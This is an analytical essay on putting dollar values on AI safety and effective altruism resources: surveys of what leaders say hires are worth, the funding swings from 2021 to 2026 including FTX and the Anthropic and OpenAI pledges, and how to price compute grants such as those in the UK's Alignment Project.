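Spread over three years, the 2018 medians come to $1 million a year for a senior hire and $150,000 a year for a junior one, on top of pay. If the junior hire costs $100,000 a year, a year of her time is worth $250,000, two and a half times the rate in 80,000 Hours' own scoring table.

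These aren't values for AI safety researchers. In 2018, ten respondents worked on the long-term future, which includes AI risk, and the others worked on areas such as building the movement, animal welfare and poverty. Typical senior hires were founders and directors of operations or research, and junior ones included events organisers and web developers.

80,000 Hours saw the similarity between the two years' results as a reason to be more confident in those from 2017. The similarity is weak evidence, because many of the same organisations took part and some respondents may have read the earlier figures before giving their own. 80,000 Hours had little confidence in the answers about the value of hires and advised readers not to change their views much because of them.

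### Three questions in 2024

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* reports answers from 25 people at a meeting for leaders of effective altruism organisations. They put a price on three different things:

| What the money would compensate for | Junior, mean | Senior, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second-choice candidate instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
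| Leaving the role empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The community not gaining a person with the lifetime impact of a typical hire | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The first question takes replacement into account, so it suits someone deciding whether to take a job that another good candidate would otherwise fill. The third concerns a whole career, and the compensation would go to the community, for example by adding to a large funder's money. The second question is the closest fit for a resource total, because the total counts work that people are actually doing.

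Even that answer is hard to convert into a value per year. The question doesn't specify how long the hire would stay, and respondents may have disagreed about whether to subtract her pay. Rethink Priorities gives a median of $95,000 for a second-choice junior candidate over an empty role, half the mean of about $190,000. It compares this with the cost of making a hire and suggests that second-choice candidates may often not be worth employing, which treats the $95,000 as their value before costs. But the literal answer to the question is the value left after costs, because an employer that leaves a role empty keeps the salary.

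The value of a researcher's time depends heavily on how the $272,222 figure is read. Suppose a junior hire costs $100,000 a year and stays for three years. If the figure is the surplus over those three years, her time is worth about $191,000 a year. If it is her full value over three years, her time is worth about $91,000 a year, less than she costs. If respondents had only a single year in mind and ignored her pay, her time is worth about $272,000 a year.

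The 2024 figures for an empty role are far below the means from 2017 and 2018, but this doesn't show that employers began to value staff less. The earlier respondents were putting a price on someone not working for any employer for three years, without allowing for a replacement.

Rethink Priorities prefers means to medians because multiplying a mean by the number of hires gives the hires' combined value. This is true if the answers differ because the organisations do, but if they differ because some people guessed badly, the worst guesses influence the mean most. Answers to each question typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two said afterwards that they had felt rushed.

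Another commenter tested whether the answers were consistent by dividing the lifetime value of a typical hire by the advantage of a first choice over a second choice. He found that a junior would need about 40 jobs in her career to produce that value, and a senior about 16. He used about $50,700 for the junior advantage, but even $88,737 gives 23 jobs, which is still far too many. One of the survey's authors replied that it is better to divide by the value of filling the role, which gives a median ratio of about 5. This seems right, since most of what a hire contributes isn't her advantage over the runner-up.

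### Prices for AI safety researchers

In the 2018 survey, eighteen people also said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add somebody to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The median answer was $2.5 million and the mean was $3.29 million. The 10th and 90th percentiles were $350,000 and $8.2 million.

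This is the price of a whole career, so it has to be spread over the years before it can go into an annual total. Over a 30-year career with no discounting, $2.5 million is about $83,000 a year. But the same survey suggests that leaders wanted people urgently. The median respondent would have given up one hire now for two equally good hires in two years, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. At that rate, the first year of the career accounts for about $730,000 of the $2.5 million. So even if the $2.5 million is right, the annual value varies almost ninefold with the discount rate.

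A later survey, *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, produced a much lower price. It drew on 50 usable replies from a blog's readers with experience in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Respondents compared the value of other things with that of one more technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. The median reply implied that giving $1 million to a smart grantmaker with good values was worth as much as eight such researchers, or $125,000 each.

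That is a twentieth of the 2018 median, but the two surveys were about different kinds of researchers. Someone who can get a job at DeepMind is probably a stronger researcher than a typical graduate of a training programme. The money was also different, since the 2018 respondents had to guess what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with its funds. Anyone who expected the last of those funds to achieve little would have been right to name a high price.

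Recent studies of hiring in AI safety describe shortages but don't estimate what employers would give up to fill them. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises what 38 people at leading organisations need, and reports that good chiefs of staff and people with policy experience are hard to find. MATS Research conducted 23 interviews in late 2025 and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of sources collected in April 2026, warns that for many roles the only published information is outdated or unreliable.

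### Why the answers are so high

80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives four explanations for the 2017 and 2018 figures: mistakes by the respondents, large differences between hires, easy fundraising, and the cost of hiring.

80,000 Hours thinks mistakes are likely, because most people seem to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought. Leaders may give too high a figure because they can easily picture the gap somebody would leave, but need longer to work out how the team would adapt or what else the money could do. They may also forget that a departure frees some of their own time, or want their organisation's work to look valuable. Their figure may instead be too low if they worry that a high one will discourage donors, or overlook the chance that a junior hire will become a manager and recruit others.

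Large differences between hires could also justify high figures. In 80,000 Hours' invented example, each of three possible hires takes up a tenth of a manager's time, worth $100,000 a year. The example ignores the hires' pay.

| Hire | Produces per year | Management time | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

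A produces only 36% more than B but adds five times as much value, and the organisation gains nothing by employing C. If B is the second choice, a leader who wants A should ask for $40,000 to hire B instead and $50,000 to leave the role empty. The gaps could be wider in practice, because someone who works independently needs little supervision and a bad hire may need a lot.

In the same example, the three hires together produce $360,000 with the help of $300,000 worth of management time. Adding up resources by summing these two figures gives $660,000, which counts the manager's time twice. The correct total is $360,000, which is the $300,000 of management time plus the $60,000 of value the hires add.

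For organisations that influence a lot of money, a good hire could plausibly be worth millions. 80,000 Hours mentions GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to the charities it recommends. If one more employee made those donations 3% more effective, the gain would be worth $3 million a year. Subtracting $1 million for management time and $100,000 for salary leaves $1.9 million a year, or $5.7 million over three years. An organisation that directs a tenth as much money would gain only $300,000 a year from the same improvement, which wouldn't cover those costs.

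The cost of hiring matters because the 2018 question was about somebody who had already been hired. 80,000 Hours supposes that finding a replacement takes a month of senior staff time, worth $100,000. That would account for 22% of the junior median in 2018 but 3% of the senior one. The delay could be a bigger loss than the search, because finding and training somebody can take over a year, and the organisation has to start again if the new hire turns out to be unsuitable.

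Employers can value extra staff this highly and still be right not to raise pay to attract them. In the 2017 survey, one respondent guessed that paying 50% more would win over one extra candidate in ten. Existing staff would need the same raise, so total costs would rise by about 30%, although those staff might also become 5–10% more productive. For the charity with ten employees and a $2 million budget, that is an extra $600,000 a year, more than the $500,000 a year at which it might value another good employee.

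### When extra money is worth little

The remaining explanation, easy fundraising, affects what the answers mean. A leader who names a sum is comparing a hire with a donation, so

stated sum = good done by the hire ÷ good done by one more dollar.

Suppose a hire would do equally good work at either of two organisations, worth 300 units of whatever they are trying to achieve. The first has many unfunded plans, and an extra $1,000 would achieve 1 unit, so its leader should ask for $300,000 to give up the hire. The second can already pay for almost everything it wants to do, and an extra $1,000 would achieve only 0.1 units, so its leader should ask for $3 million, even though the hire is no more useful there. A high answer can therefore mean that staff are very valuable, or that the employer has little use for more money.

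80,000 Hours points out that it asked only about donations to the respondent's own organisation. In theory, a leader with no use for the money would accept less, because they could pass it on to somebody who needed it. Many respondents probably didn't consider this. The same leader might also give a much higher answer in a year when donors are generous.

Other answers suggest that easy fundraising explains part of the result. In 2018, leaders rated the shortage of talent at 2.8 and the shortage of funding at 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4. In 2017, they had estimated how much more good they would do over three years with twice the funding, and with twice as many equally good applicants. The average answers were 36% for funding and 48% for applicants, so money was still worth a good deal to most of them. But at the 10th percentile, doubling the funding would have added only 4%. An organisation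 in that position would ask for a very large sum to give up even an ordinary employee, so easy fundraising may explain the highest answers better than the typical ones.

80,000 Hours later drafted a question that would avoid the problem. A genie offers a leader either a new applicant or a sum of money to share among any people and organisations she chooses. The applicant is better than the runner-up by as much as her last hire seemed to be. She would then weigh the applicant against the best use of the money anywhere, which would make answers from rich and poor organisations easier to compare. The third question in 2024 works in much the same way, because the compensation goes to the whole community.

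If stated values go into a resource total, the total can grow without anyone doing more work. Suppose leaders value the time of 100 researchers at $300,000 each, or $30 million in total. The next year, donations rise so much that an extra dollar is only half as useful, and the leaders would want $600,000 to give up each researcher's time. The same researchers' time is now counted as $60 million. A donor could correctly infer that an extra dollar achieves half as much as before, but someone comparing the two years' totals would wrongly conclude that the amount of research had doubled.

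### One person's value and the whole workforce

Leaders who put a value on a researcher are estimating the loss of one person while everybody else stays. This marginal value can be very different from the average, which is the value of the whole group divided by its size, so multiplying it by the number of people in a field may not give the value of the whole field.

Suppose the first researcher on a problem adds $1 million of value, the second $500,000, the third $333,000, and so on down to $100,000 for the tenth. If all ten are equally good, losing any one would reduce the total by $100,000. Multiplying that by ten gives $1 million, but together they add about $2.9 million.

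When people depend on one another, adding up their individual values instead gives too high a total. If four people are working on a project worth $1 million and each is essential, losing any one of them costs $1 million, so their values add up to $4 million. A small organisation's founder and its director of operations may both be essential in this way, which is one reason to suspect that the values for senior hires in 2018 would add up to too much.

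Valuing researchers by the advantage of an employer's first choice over its second creates another problem, because one employer's second choice is often another's first. If every organisation lost its preferred candidate at once, many of the intended replacements would be gone too.

Each extra dollar also does less good when the sums are large. In a separate poll in 2017, 20 people estimated how much more good a well-informed donor could do with $1 billion than with $100 million. Their median answer was 4.5 times as much, which implies that the additional $900 million would do about 39% as much good per dollar as the first $100 million. So although $3 million might compensate the community for losing one senior person, $900 million probably wouldn't make up for losing 300.

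Commenters on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* argued about a related difference, between typical and marginal researchers. One noted that the survey's rounded figure of $100,000 per researcher was four to five times what MATS spent to add one more place. Another objected that the extra person admitted would be worse than the median graduate, and that other people had already paid for much of what MATS participants know when they arrive. The first replied that mentors look for different things, so there is no single ranking of applicants from best to worst. The survey asked about adding one graduate of typical quality to an existing field, so its $125,000 can't simply be multiplied by the number of researchers either.

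Salaries add up to money that employers spent, but nobody pays the values that employers state. Suppose a field has 500 people and combined budgets of $100 million. Adding a surplus of $150,000 per person, the 2018 junior median spread over three years, brings the total to $175 million. The senior median, spread the same way, adds $1 million per person and brings the total to $600 million. Compared with counting only the budgets, and assuming logarithmic returns, the next dollar would look 57% as valuable with the junior median and 17% as valuable with the senior median.

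Stated values are better suited to decisions about one person, such as whether to take a job or donate instead. Rethink Priorities suggests that a project would seem to justify an annual budget of $2 million if it recruits one typical junior employee a year who wouldn't otherwise have joined the community. At that rate, recruiting 500 such people a year would justify $1 billion, but at that scale an additional recruit and an additional dollar would both be worth quite different amounts than they are now.

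## How the scarcity of money and people changed from 2021 to 2026

The dollar value of a researcher's year depends on how many dollars are available, and in effective altruism that amount changed quickly. In 2021 donors had promised the movement far more money than its organisations were spending. A large part of that money disappeared at the end of 2022. By 2026 the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety couldn't hire enough people to give its money away.

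### The funding overhang of 2021

In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Benjamin Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. Nearly half of this was from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose foundation, Good Ventures, supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. Todd counted 90% of Moskovitz's fortune, as well as $16.5 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. He warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion, that FTX could lose 80% of its value in a crash, and that its founders would drive down the price if they tried to sell much of their stake.

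He compared this money with about 7,400 active members, a number he estimated by adjusting a survey for people who hadn't answered. He put the movement's spending at about $420 million a year, or 0.9% of the committed money.

These figures cover every cause, and AI safety had a different mix of money and people. In a talk that October, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd explained that global health received the most money, while the most engaged members were more likely to work on AI or on building the movement. A global health charity can hire capable people from outside the movement, but AI safety had no established field to recruit from.

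A funding overhang exists when donors have committed more money to a cause than its people and projects can currently use well. Todd illustrated this with round numbers he called semi-made-up. He assumed that the committed money could pay out 2% a year forever, that donors would employ 30% of active members, and that each employee would cost $100,000 a year. The last column removes the FTX money and changes nothing else.

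| | 2015 | 2021 | 2021 without FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion | $33.5 billion |
| Yearly income at 2% | $200 million | $1 billion | $670 million |
| Active members | 2,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them | $75 million | $225 million | $225 million |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million | $445 million |

The result depends on the assumed payout. Spending the money down over 30 years would allow a payout of 3–4% a year, and at 4% the overhang in 2021 would be almost $1.8 billion. The result also assumes that salaries are the only use for the money. A charity that buys malaria nets can spend millions without employing many more people, which is one reason Todd thought an overhang was less obvious in global health than in work on the long-term future, including AI risk.

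80,000 Hours also compared the money with the value of the members' work. Todd guessed that a member's work is worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year and that the average career has 20 years left, after allowing for people who drop out. Each member's remaining work would then be worth $1 million to $10 million, and the work of all 7,400 would be worth $7.4 billion to $74 billion. His central figure was about $20 billion, which implies $135,000 a year per member. He concluded that the work was probably worth less than the money, whereas in the wider economy people's skills are normally worth more than physical capital. But the work would be worth more than the $46 billion if the average member contributed over $311,000 a year, which is within his range.

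The committed money was worth more than twice the lifetime value of the movement's labour, but the movement used similar amounts of both each year. Many members were young and still building up skills, so Todd guessed that the movement was using only 1–2% of the lifetime value of its labour each year. On his central figure, that is $200 million to $400 million, not far below the $420 million it was spending. These two amounts overlap, because part of the $420 million paid for part of the labour.

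### Why Todd regretted the term

In his October talk, Todd said he had probably been wrong to speak of a "funding overhang", because the phrase made fundraising sound easy. He had the same regret about an earlier phrase, "talent constrained", which made getting a job sound easy. He preferred to say that plenty of money was available for any project above the funders' bar, but that the bar was very high. In global development, a project had to be roughly as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell considered 15 times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor households. The bar for AI safety was harder to define, but Todd thought projects with a reasonable chance of doing something useful could often get funding.

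He was correcting only the term. In the same talk he repeated the $46 billion estimate and argued that yearly spending needed to rise from about $400 million to over $1 billion, although many existing projects would struggle to use more than $10 million a year well. Funders with a large stock of money can still reject a grant application if they expect to find something better later.

Todd also used two very different exchange rates between people and money in the talk. He counted each person as $100,000 a year to combine the two in one chart of the movement's causes. But he said he would often rather have someone suited to a role such as grantmaker or project founder, especially a senior one, than millions of extra dollars a year, and in some cases more than $10 million. The rates are consistent because the lower one is for an average member and the higher one is for an unusually good candidate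 for a scarce role. Counting all 7,400 members at $10 million each would have valued their work at $74 billion a year.

### The FTX money disappears

When Todd made his estimate, the FTX founders were giving away only millions of dollars a year. Their foundation's Future Fund began making much larger grants in 2022. According to a commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, it awarded about $150 million to $200 million, and several of the biggest recipients were bioscience companies with no clear connection to effective altruism. So only part of the money went to AI safety, and even the full amount is about 1% of the $16.5 billion that Todd counted.

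By spring 2022, some people in the movement already worried that money had become too easy to get. One of them described applicants who boasted of winning grants by pretending to care about a cause. If such stories were typical, an extra dollar bought less useful work than before, and that alone made a good researcher worth more dollars.

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, some nonprofits had already planned around grants that never arrived, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Others had to worry that the people recovering FTX's assets could reclaim grants already paid out. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative returned money voluntarily, and the charity group Effective Ventures repaid some in a settlement. A commenter who mentions these two cases wasn't sure how often recipients had to pay money back.

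Adding up research spending gives the right annual total even when grants are reclaimed, unlike adding up grants. Suppose a nonprofit received $1 million in 2022, spent $600,000 on research that year and returned the full $1 million in 2023. A list of grants would show $1 million for 2022, although the nonprofit used $600,000 of resources. The repayment in 2023 paid for no research, but it reduced what the nonprofit could do, because $600,000 of it had to come from reserves or other donors.

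The effect on AI safety in particular is harder to measure. One person in the field recalled in 2026 that FTX had perhaps doubled the money available for AI safety, and that many people left their jobs to start organisations. By this account, funding then fell back to about its earlier level, but many more people were doing the work, so a project had to be much better to get a grant. The same person guessed that hundreds might have made career decisions that set them back and that they later regretted.

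Todd's method wouldn't have predicted such a shortage. Without the FTX money, the table still shows an overhang of $445 million a year. That figure assumes that donors spend all the income their wealth could produce, but in 2021 they were spending less than half of it. A nonprofit that has just lost a grant can't pay salaries with money that another donor plans to give away in ten years.

### Too few grantmakers in 2026

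Good Ventures' spending has grown greatly since 2021. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, expected to direct about $1 billion of the foundation's money to AI work in 2026, although Manifund describes the same amount as covering catastrophic risks more broadly. In 2021, all of Open Philanthropy's causes together received roughly a quarter of that each year. Moskovitz's personal fortune shrank while spending on AI safety rose. He had $25 billion in 2021, and Transformer's March 2026 comparison of his fortune with the Anthropic founders' pledges implies that he had about $10 billion by then. Some of the difference may be money he had already given away or moved into nonprofits.

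Coefficient Giving now says it lacks the staff to spend faster. When it advertised for AI grantmakers in the spring of 2026, it expected each one to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If it hired one fewer, the money that person would have directed would usually go unspent for another year. It extended the application deadline because too few people applied.

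Some evidence besides the advertisement supports this. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team roughly tripled in size over a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The organisation judged that impact per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had been running out of good projects, the additional grants should have been noticeably worse. However, Coefficient Giving was assessing its own decisions, and it was too early to know what many of the grants would achieve.

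One of its grantmakers estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Dividing the $1.85 billion on Manifund's list for 2026 among them gives $31 million to $62 million each, consistent with the figure in the advertisement.

If a grantmaker directs $30 million that would otherwise wait a year, their contribution is getting it spent a year sooner. With a discount rate of 10% a year, that is worth about $2.7 million. At the 41% rate implied by effective altruism leaders' answers in 2018, it is worth about $8.7 million. The contribution is larger if the shortage of grantmakers continues, because the backlog may then never clear. A resource total already includes the $30 million as grants, so the grantmaker adds only their own time to it.

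### The dispute over what is scarce

A commenter who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found Coefficient Giving's account puzzling. He named five organisations that he thought could immediately put an extra $10 million to good use: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund's temporary grantmakers, hired for a month or two, direct millions of dollars to groups like these because the groups seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

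Coefficient Giving's representative declined to discuss particular organisations but gave several reasons why a good one might still need money:

- It may want a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- It may have useful plans that still fall below Coefficient Giving's bar.
- Its need may be recent, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for staff to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

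He added that new staff on his team would probably spend most of their time working out what the field lacks and recruiting founders to provide it. This takes far longer than responding to applications.

The reply convincingly explains why there can be both a shortage of grantmakers and unfunded organisations, but it also concedes much of the objection. Two of its four reasons are delays caused by a lack of staff, which somebody else could fix by deciding quickly. Giving each of the five organisations $10 million would cost $50 million, or 5% of Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants for the year. That is a lot for the recipients but wouldn't use up the money waiting to be granted. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

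The commenters also disagreed about which people are scarce. An earlier answer from Coefficient Giving had suggested that grantmakers needed around six years of experience. Its representative said that generalist roles often suit people straight out of university, and gave four examples from his own team. Somebody replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. As Todd had found with "talent constrained", an employer can badly need staff and still turn most applicants away. It can also hire only as many beginners as its managers can supervise.

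A dollar's value also depends on which funder spends it, so the exchange rate between money and researcher time varies between funders as well as from year to year. Coefficient Giving estimates that the opportunities it recommends to other donors are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures can't or won't fund some kinds of work. As a private foundation, Good Ventures can't pay for political campaigns and has little freedom to support lobbying. If the estimate is right, a researcher worth $300,000 of Good Ventures' money is worth $60,000 to $150,000 of an independent donor's.

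### Pledges from AI companies

Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. In March 2026, Transformer valued the Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth at $37.8 billion. By October it was worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). It was worth $112 billion at the price of $83 a share that the company set on 18 November, the day before trading began. The pledge's value had nearly tripled in eight months, but the increase had not yet funded any additional work.

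The founders' promise is one of three large commitments. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the terms of each. The values below use the closing share price of $87.64 on 23 November.

| Commitment | Approximate value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for giving it away |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $70 billion | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |
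| Founders' pledge | $118 billion | Not legally binding; founders can't sell most shares for up to a year |

Together they come to about $262 billion, 140 times the amount on Manifund's list for AI safety in 2026. Assuming logarithmic returns, adding that to the year's grants would make the next dollar look less than 1% as valuable as it would if only the grants were counted.

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers affected by AI. The company plans to keep its own safety research in-house rather than pay for it through the fund. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that employees can choose their own causes and that charities working on poverty and animal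 welfare also hope to benefit. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Those who put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for later donations, will have no deadline for giving that money to charities.

Some AI safety organisations will refuse part of the money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives. METR was one of the five organisations the commenter thought could use another $10 million. A surge in Anthropic wealth might therefore leave it as short of money as before, unless other donors respond by shifting their giving to it.

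The OpenAI Foundation shows how large the gap between wealth and spending can be. At the end of 2025 it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, but it gave away only about $41 million in 2025, or about 0.025% of that amount, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A slow start isn't surprising, because the foundation had only $14 million on hand when the year began and didn't receive the stake until OpenAI completed its restructuring in October.

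The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since sped up. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Only some of that is for AI safety. The foundation lists AI Resilience, its work on AI's risks and benefits, as one of three priority programmes, which also include medical research. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes $50 million, announced in October, for 163 local nonprofits that provide community services, arts and journalism. Manifund expects the foundation to contribute $250 million to AI safety in 2026, so even counting only its approved commitments could overstate its contribution to AI safety fourfold.

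### Turning wealth into a yearly amount

Todd argued that the stock of committed money is the better measure of a movement's growth, because it determines how much the movement can eventually spend. Donors may have good reasons to wait, such as learning more or hiring grantmakers first. Someone deciding whether to give now also needs to consider future money. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics at the nonprofit SecureBio, reasoned that if large sums are about to reach the charities he cares about, his own donations are worth more before that money arrives.

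The way to take account of a pledge is to forecast the spending it will produce:

yearly effort = committed wealth × share that donors will honour × share for AI safety × share spent each year.

If donors honour 60% of the $262 billion and devote 20% of that to AI safety, spending 5% of it a year would provide about $1.6 billion annually, and spending 1% would provide about $310 million. Added to the $1.85 billion for 2026, the higher amount would make a later dollar worth 54% as much as one spent now, and the lower amount would make it worth 86% as much. The analyst has to guess all three shares, and the share that donors honour can turn out to be close to zero, as it did with FTX. A forecast like this should be reported separately from the 2026 total.

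The exchange rate for people needs similar care. In an invented AI safety field that follows the course described for 2021 to 2023, money doubles, more people join, and the extra money then disappears. If the field's output depends on the product of the square roots of its money and its workforce, a rule somebody at 80,000 Hours once considered, then a 1% increase in people is worth as much as a 1% increase in money. One more person is therefore worth the field's total money divided by its number of people.

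| | Money per year | People | Value of one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | $100 million | 500 | $200,000 |
| During the boom | $200 million | 500 | $400,000 |
| After the collapse | $100 million | 750 | $133,000 |

The value of a person falls by two-thirds between the boom and its aftermath, even though nobody became less capable. The fall is even larger if money and people replace each other less easily than under the square-root rule. An analyst who kept using $400,000 per person after the collapse would value the work of the 750 people at $300 million instead of $100 million. She would also advise a donor to pay for recruitment when the field already had more people than it could afford to employ.

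A single rate of $200,000 would undervalue a new researcher by half in the boom and overvalue one by half after the collapse, so it would mislead someone choosing between a job and a donation in either period. It is still better for measuring the field's growth, because using each period's own rate would make the value of the work appear to fall from $200 million to $100 million even though the workforce grew by 50%.

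## Valuing compute grants

An analyst can value an hour on the same chip at $1.40 or $11.06, depending on whose price they use, even though public rental prices should make compute easier to value than a researcher's year.

A compute grant is a gift of computing instead of money. A company or university may let researchers use its chips for a fixed number of hours. A cloud company may give credits for renting its machines. An AI company may give credits for querying one of its models, so that researchers can test it thousands of times without paying. These credits cover the cost of computing but don't give researchers access to models that the public can't use.

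### Several prices for the same hour

Suppose a research group receives 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI researchers use. That is enough to run 100 H100s for about four days.

| Price | Per hour | 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| List price at a large cloud company | $11.06 | $110,600 |
| Market rent | $2.95 | $29,500 |
| Cost to the chip's owner | $1.40 | $14,000 |
| Worth to the group (invented example) | $1.78 on average | $17,800 |

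The list price is Google's rate for customers who rent without a long contract, quoted in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). The market rent for 28 November comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The owner's cost, spread over five years, comes from *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

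The cost of the gift to the giver depends on what the chips would otherwise have been doing. If they would have stood idle, the owner pays for little more than the electricity. If a customer was waiting to rent them, the owner gives up the $2.95 that customer would have paid.

The gift's value to the group depends on its plans. Suppose the group would have rented 4,000 hours anyway, so the gift saves it $11,800. It uses the other 6,000 hours for less important experiments, for which it would have paid only $1 an hour, so those hours are worth $6,000 to it. The whole gift is then worth $17,800 to the group, about 60% of the market rent.

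A group that can rent all the chips it wants should never value the grant above its market rent of $29,500, because that much cash would buy the same hours or something more useful. But when chips are sold out, guaranteed time on one can be worth more than the posted price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026, providers had sold out of every type of chip they normally rent on demand. When the firm looked for just 64 H100s or similar chips, half the providers it asked had none.

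For a resource total, the market rent is the best of these prices. It gives the same experiment the same value whether the chips belong to Google or a small provider, and it doesn't require asking recipients what else they would have done. It is still approximate. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed rentals at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate at $3.53, although the two measures cover different providers and periods.

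Cloud credits should be counted at less than their face value, which assumes the list price. At Google's list price, $100,000 in credits buys about 9,000 H100-hours, which would cost $26,700 at the market rental rate, so using face value would overstate the gift by a factor of 3.7. The error is smaller if the recipient gets a discount or needs other services that the large cloud companies provide.

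### When rents change

AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If rental prices fall to match, a $100,000 grant made three years from now will buy 2.2 times as much computing as one made today, enough for more than twice as many experiments of the same size.

Recently, though, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract has risen, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. A $100,000 grant would buy 58,800 hours at the first price and 42,600 at the second, or 28% fewer.

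Rents for older and newer chips have also moved in opposite directions. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares median posted rents in October 2024 and November 2026. The rent for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, so a fixed grant now buys 67% more hours on them. The rent for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, so the same grant buys 61% fewer hours. Part of that rise may reflect more powerful chips joining the listings, and an hour on those chips is worth more.

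A donor comparing her gift with this year's total can count dollars. She pays the same price to rent compute as everyone else, so her $1,000 is 0.1% of $1 million spent on compute, whatever that price is. Someone who wants to know whether the field is running more experiments should measure the amount of computation instead.

A cumulative total of compute spending needs to be adjusted for changes in rental prices. Suppose a field spends $1 million on compute in each of two years, and rental prices halve between them. The first year's compute would cost only $500,000 at the new price, so the field has bought $1.5 million worth at today's prices. One more dollar therefore increases the total by a third more, in percentage terms, than it would if the total were counted as $2 million.

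### The UK's Alignment Project

Funders often announce cash and compute together. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended, with "over £15 million" from governments, companies and philanthropists. It offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon, and investment from private funders for commercial work.

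The total later reached £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* attributes the increase to £12 million in additional funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

The institute's announcements don't make clear whether the headline total includes the Amazon credits. Amazon was one of the original backers, and credits are the only contribution it described at the launch, which suggests that they are part of the £15 million. The institute also describes the £27 million as supporting both compute and people. But it listed credits separately from grants at the launch, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the programme's own page, reports that over £27 million has been awarded to more than 60 projects. That would be an odd description if the sum included credits that researchers might never use.

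If the £27 million total includes the credits, the programme has £22 million in other support and up to £5 million in credits; otherwise, it has up to £32 million altogether. The credits may be worth less than £5 million, because at prices like Google's they would buy computing with a market rent of about £1.3 million. The programme's value could therefore be from £23.3 million to £32 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million may not all be cash, since the programme now also offers credits for model queries.

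This uncertainty hardly affects a total for the whole field, because £5 million is well under 1% of the $1.85 billion on Manifund's list for 2026. Until the institute publishes a breakdown, an analyst should record £27 million and not add the credits. But adding that figure to Manifund's list would count some money twice, because the list already includes at least one of the programme's backers, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

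Even if researchers use all the credits, these would make up only 16–19% of the programme's support at face value. Researchers may also spend some of their cash on compute, but many funded projects are in fields such as mathematics and economics, where a shortage of chips is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Does a shortage of compute limit safety research?

The value of a compute grant depends partly on whether compute is the research group's binding constraint, meaning that more chips would help it much more than another researcher would. It also depends on whether the group could buy chips if it had the cash, because then its real shortage is money.

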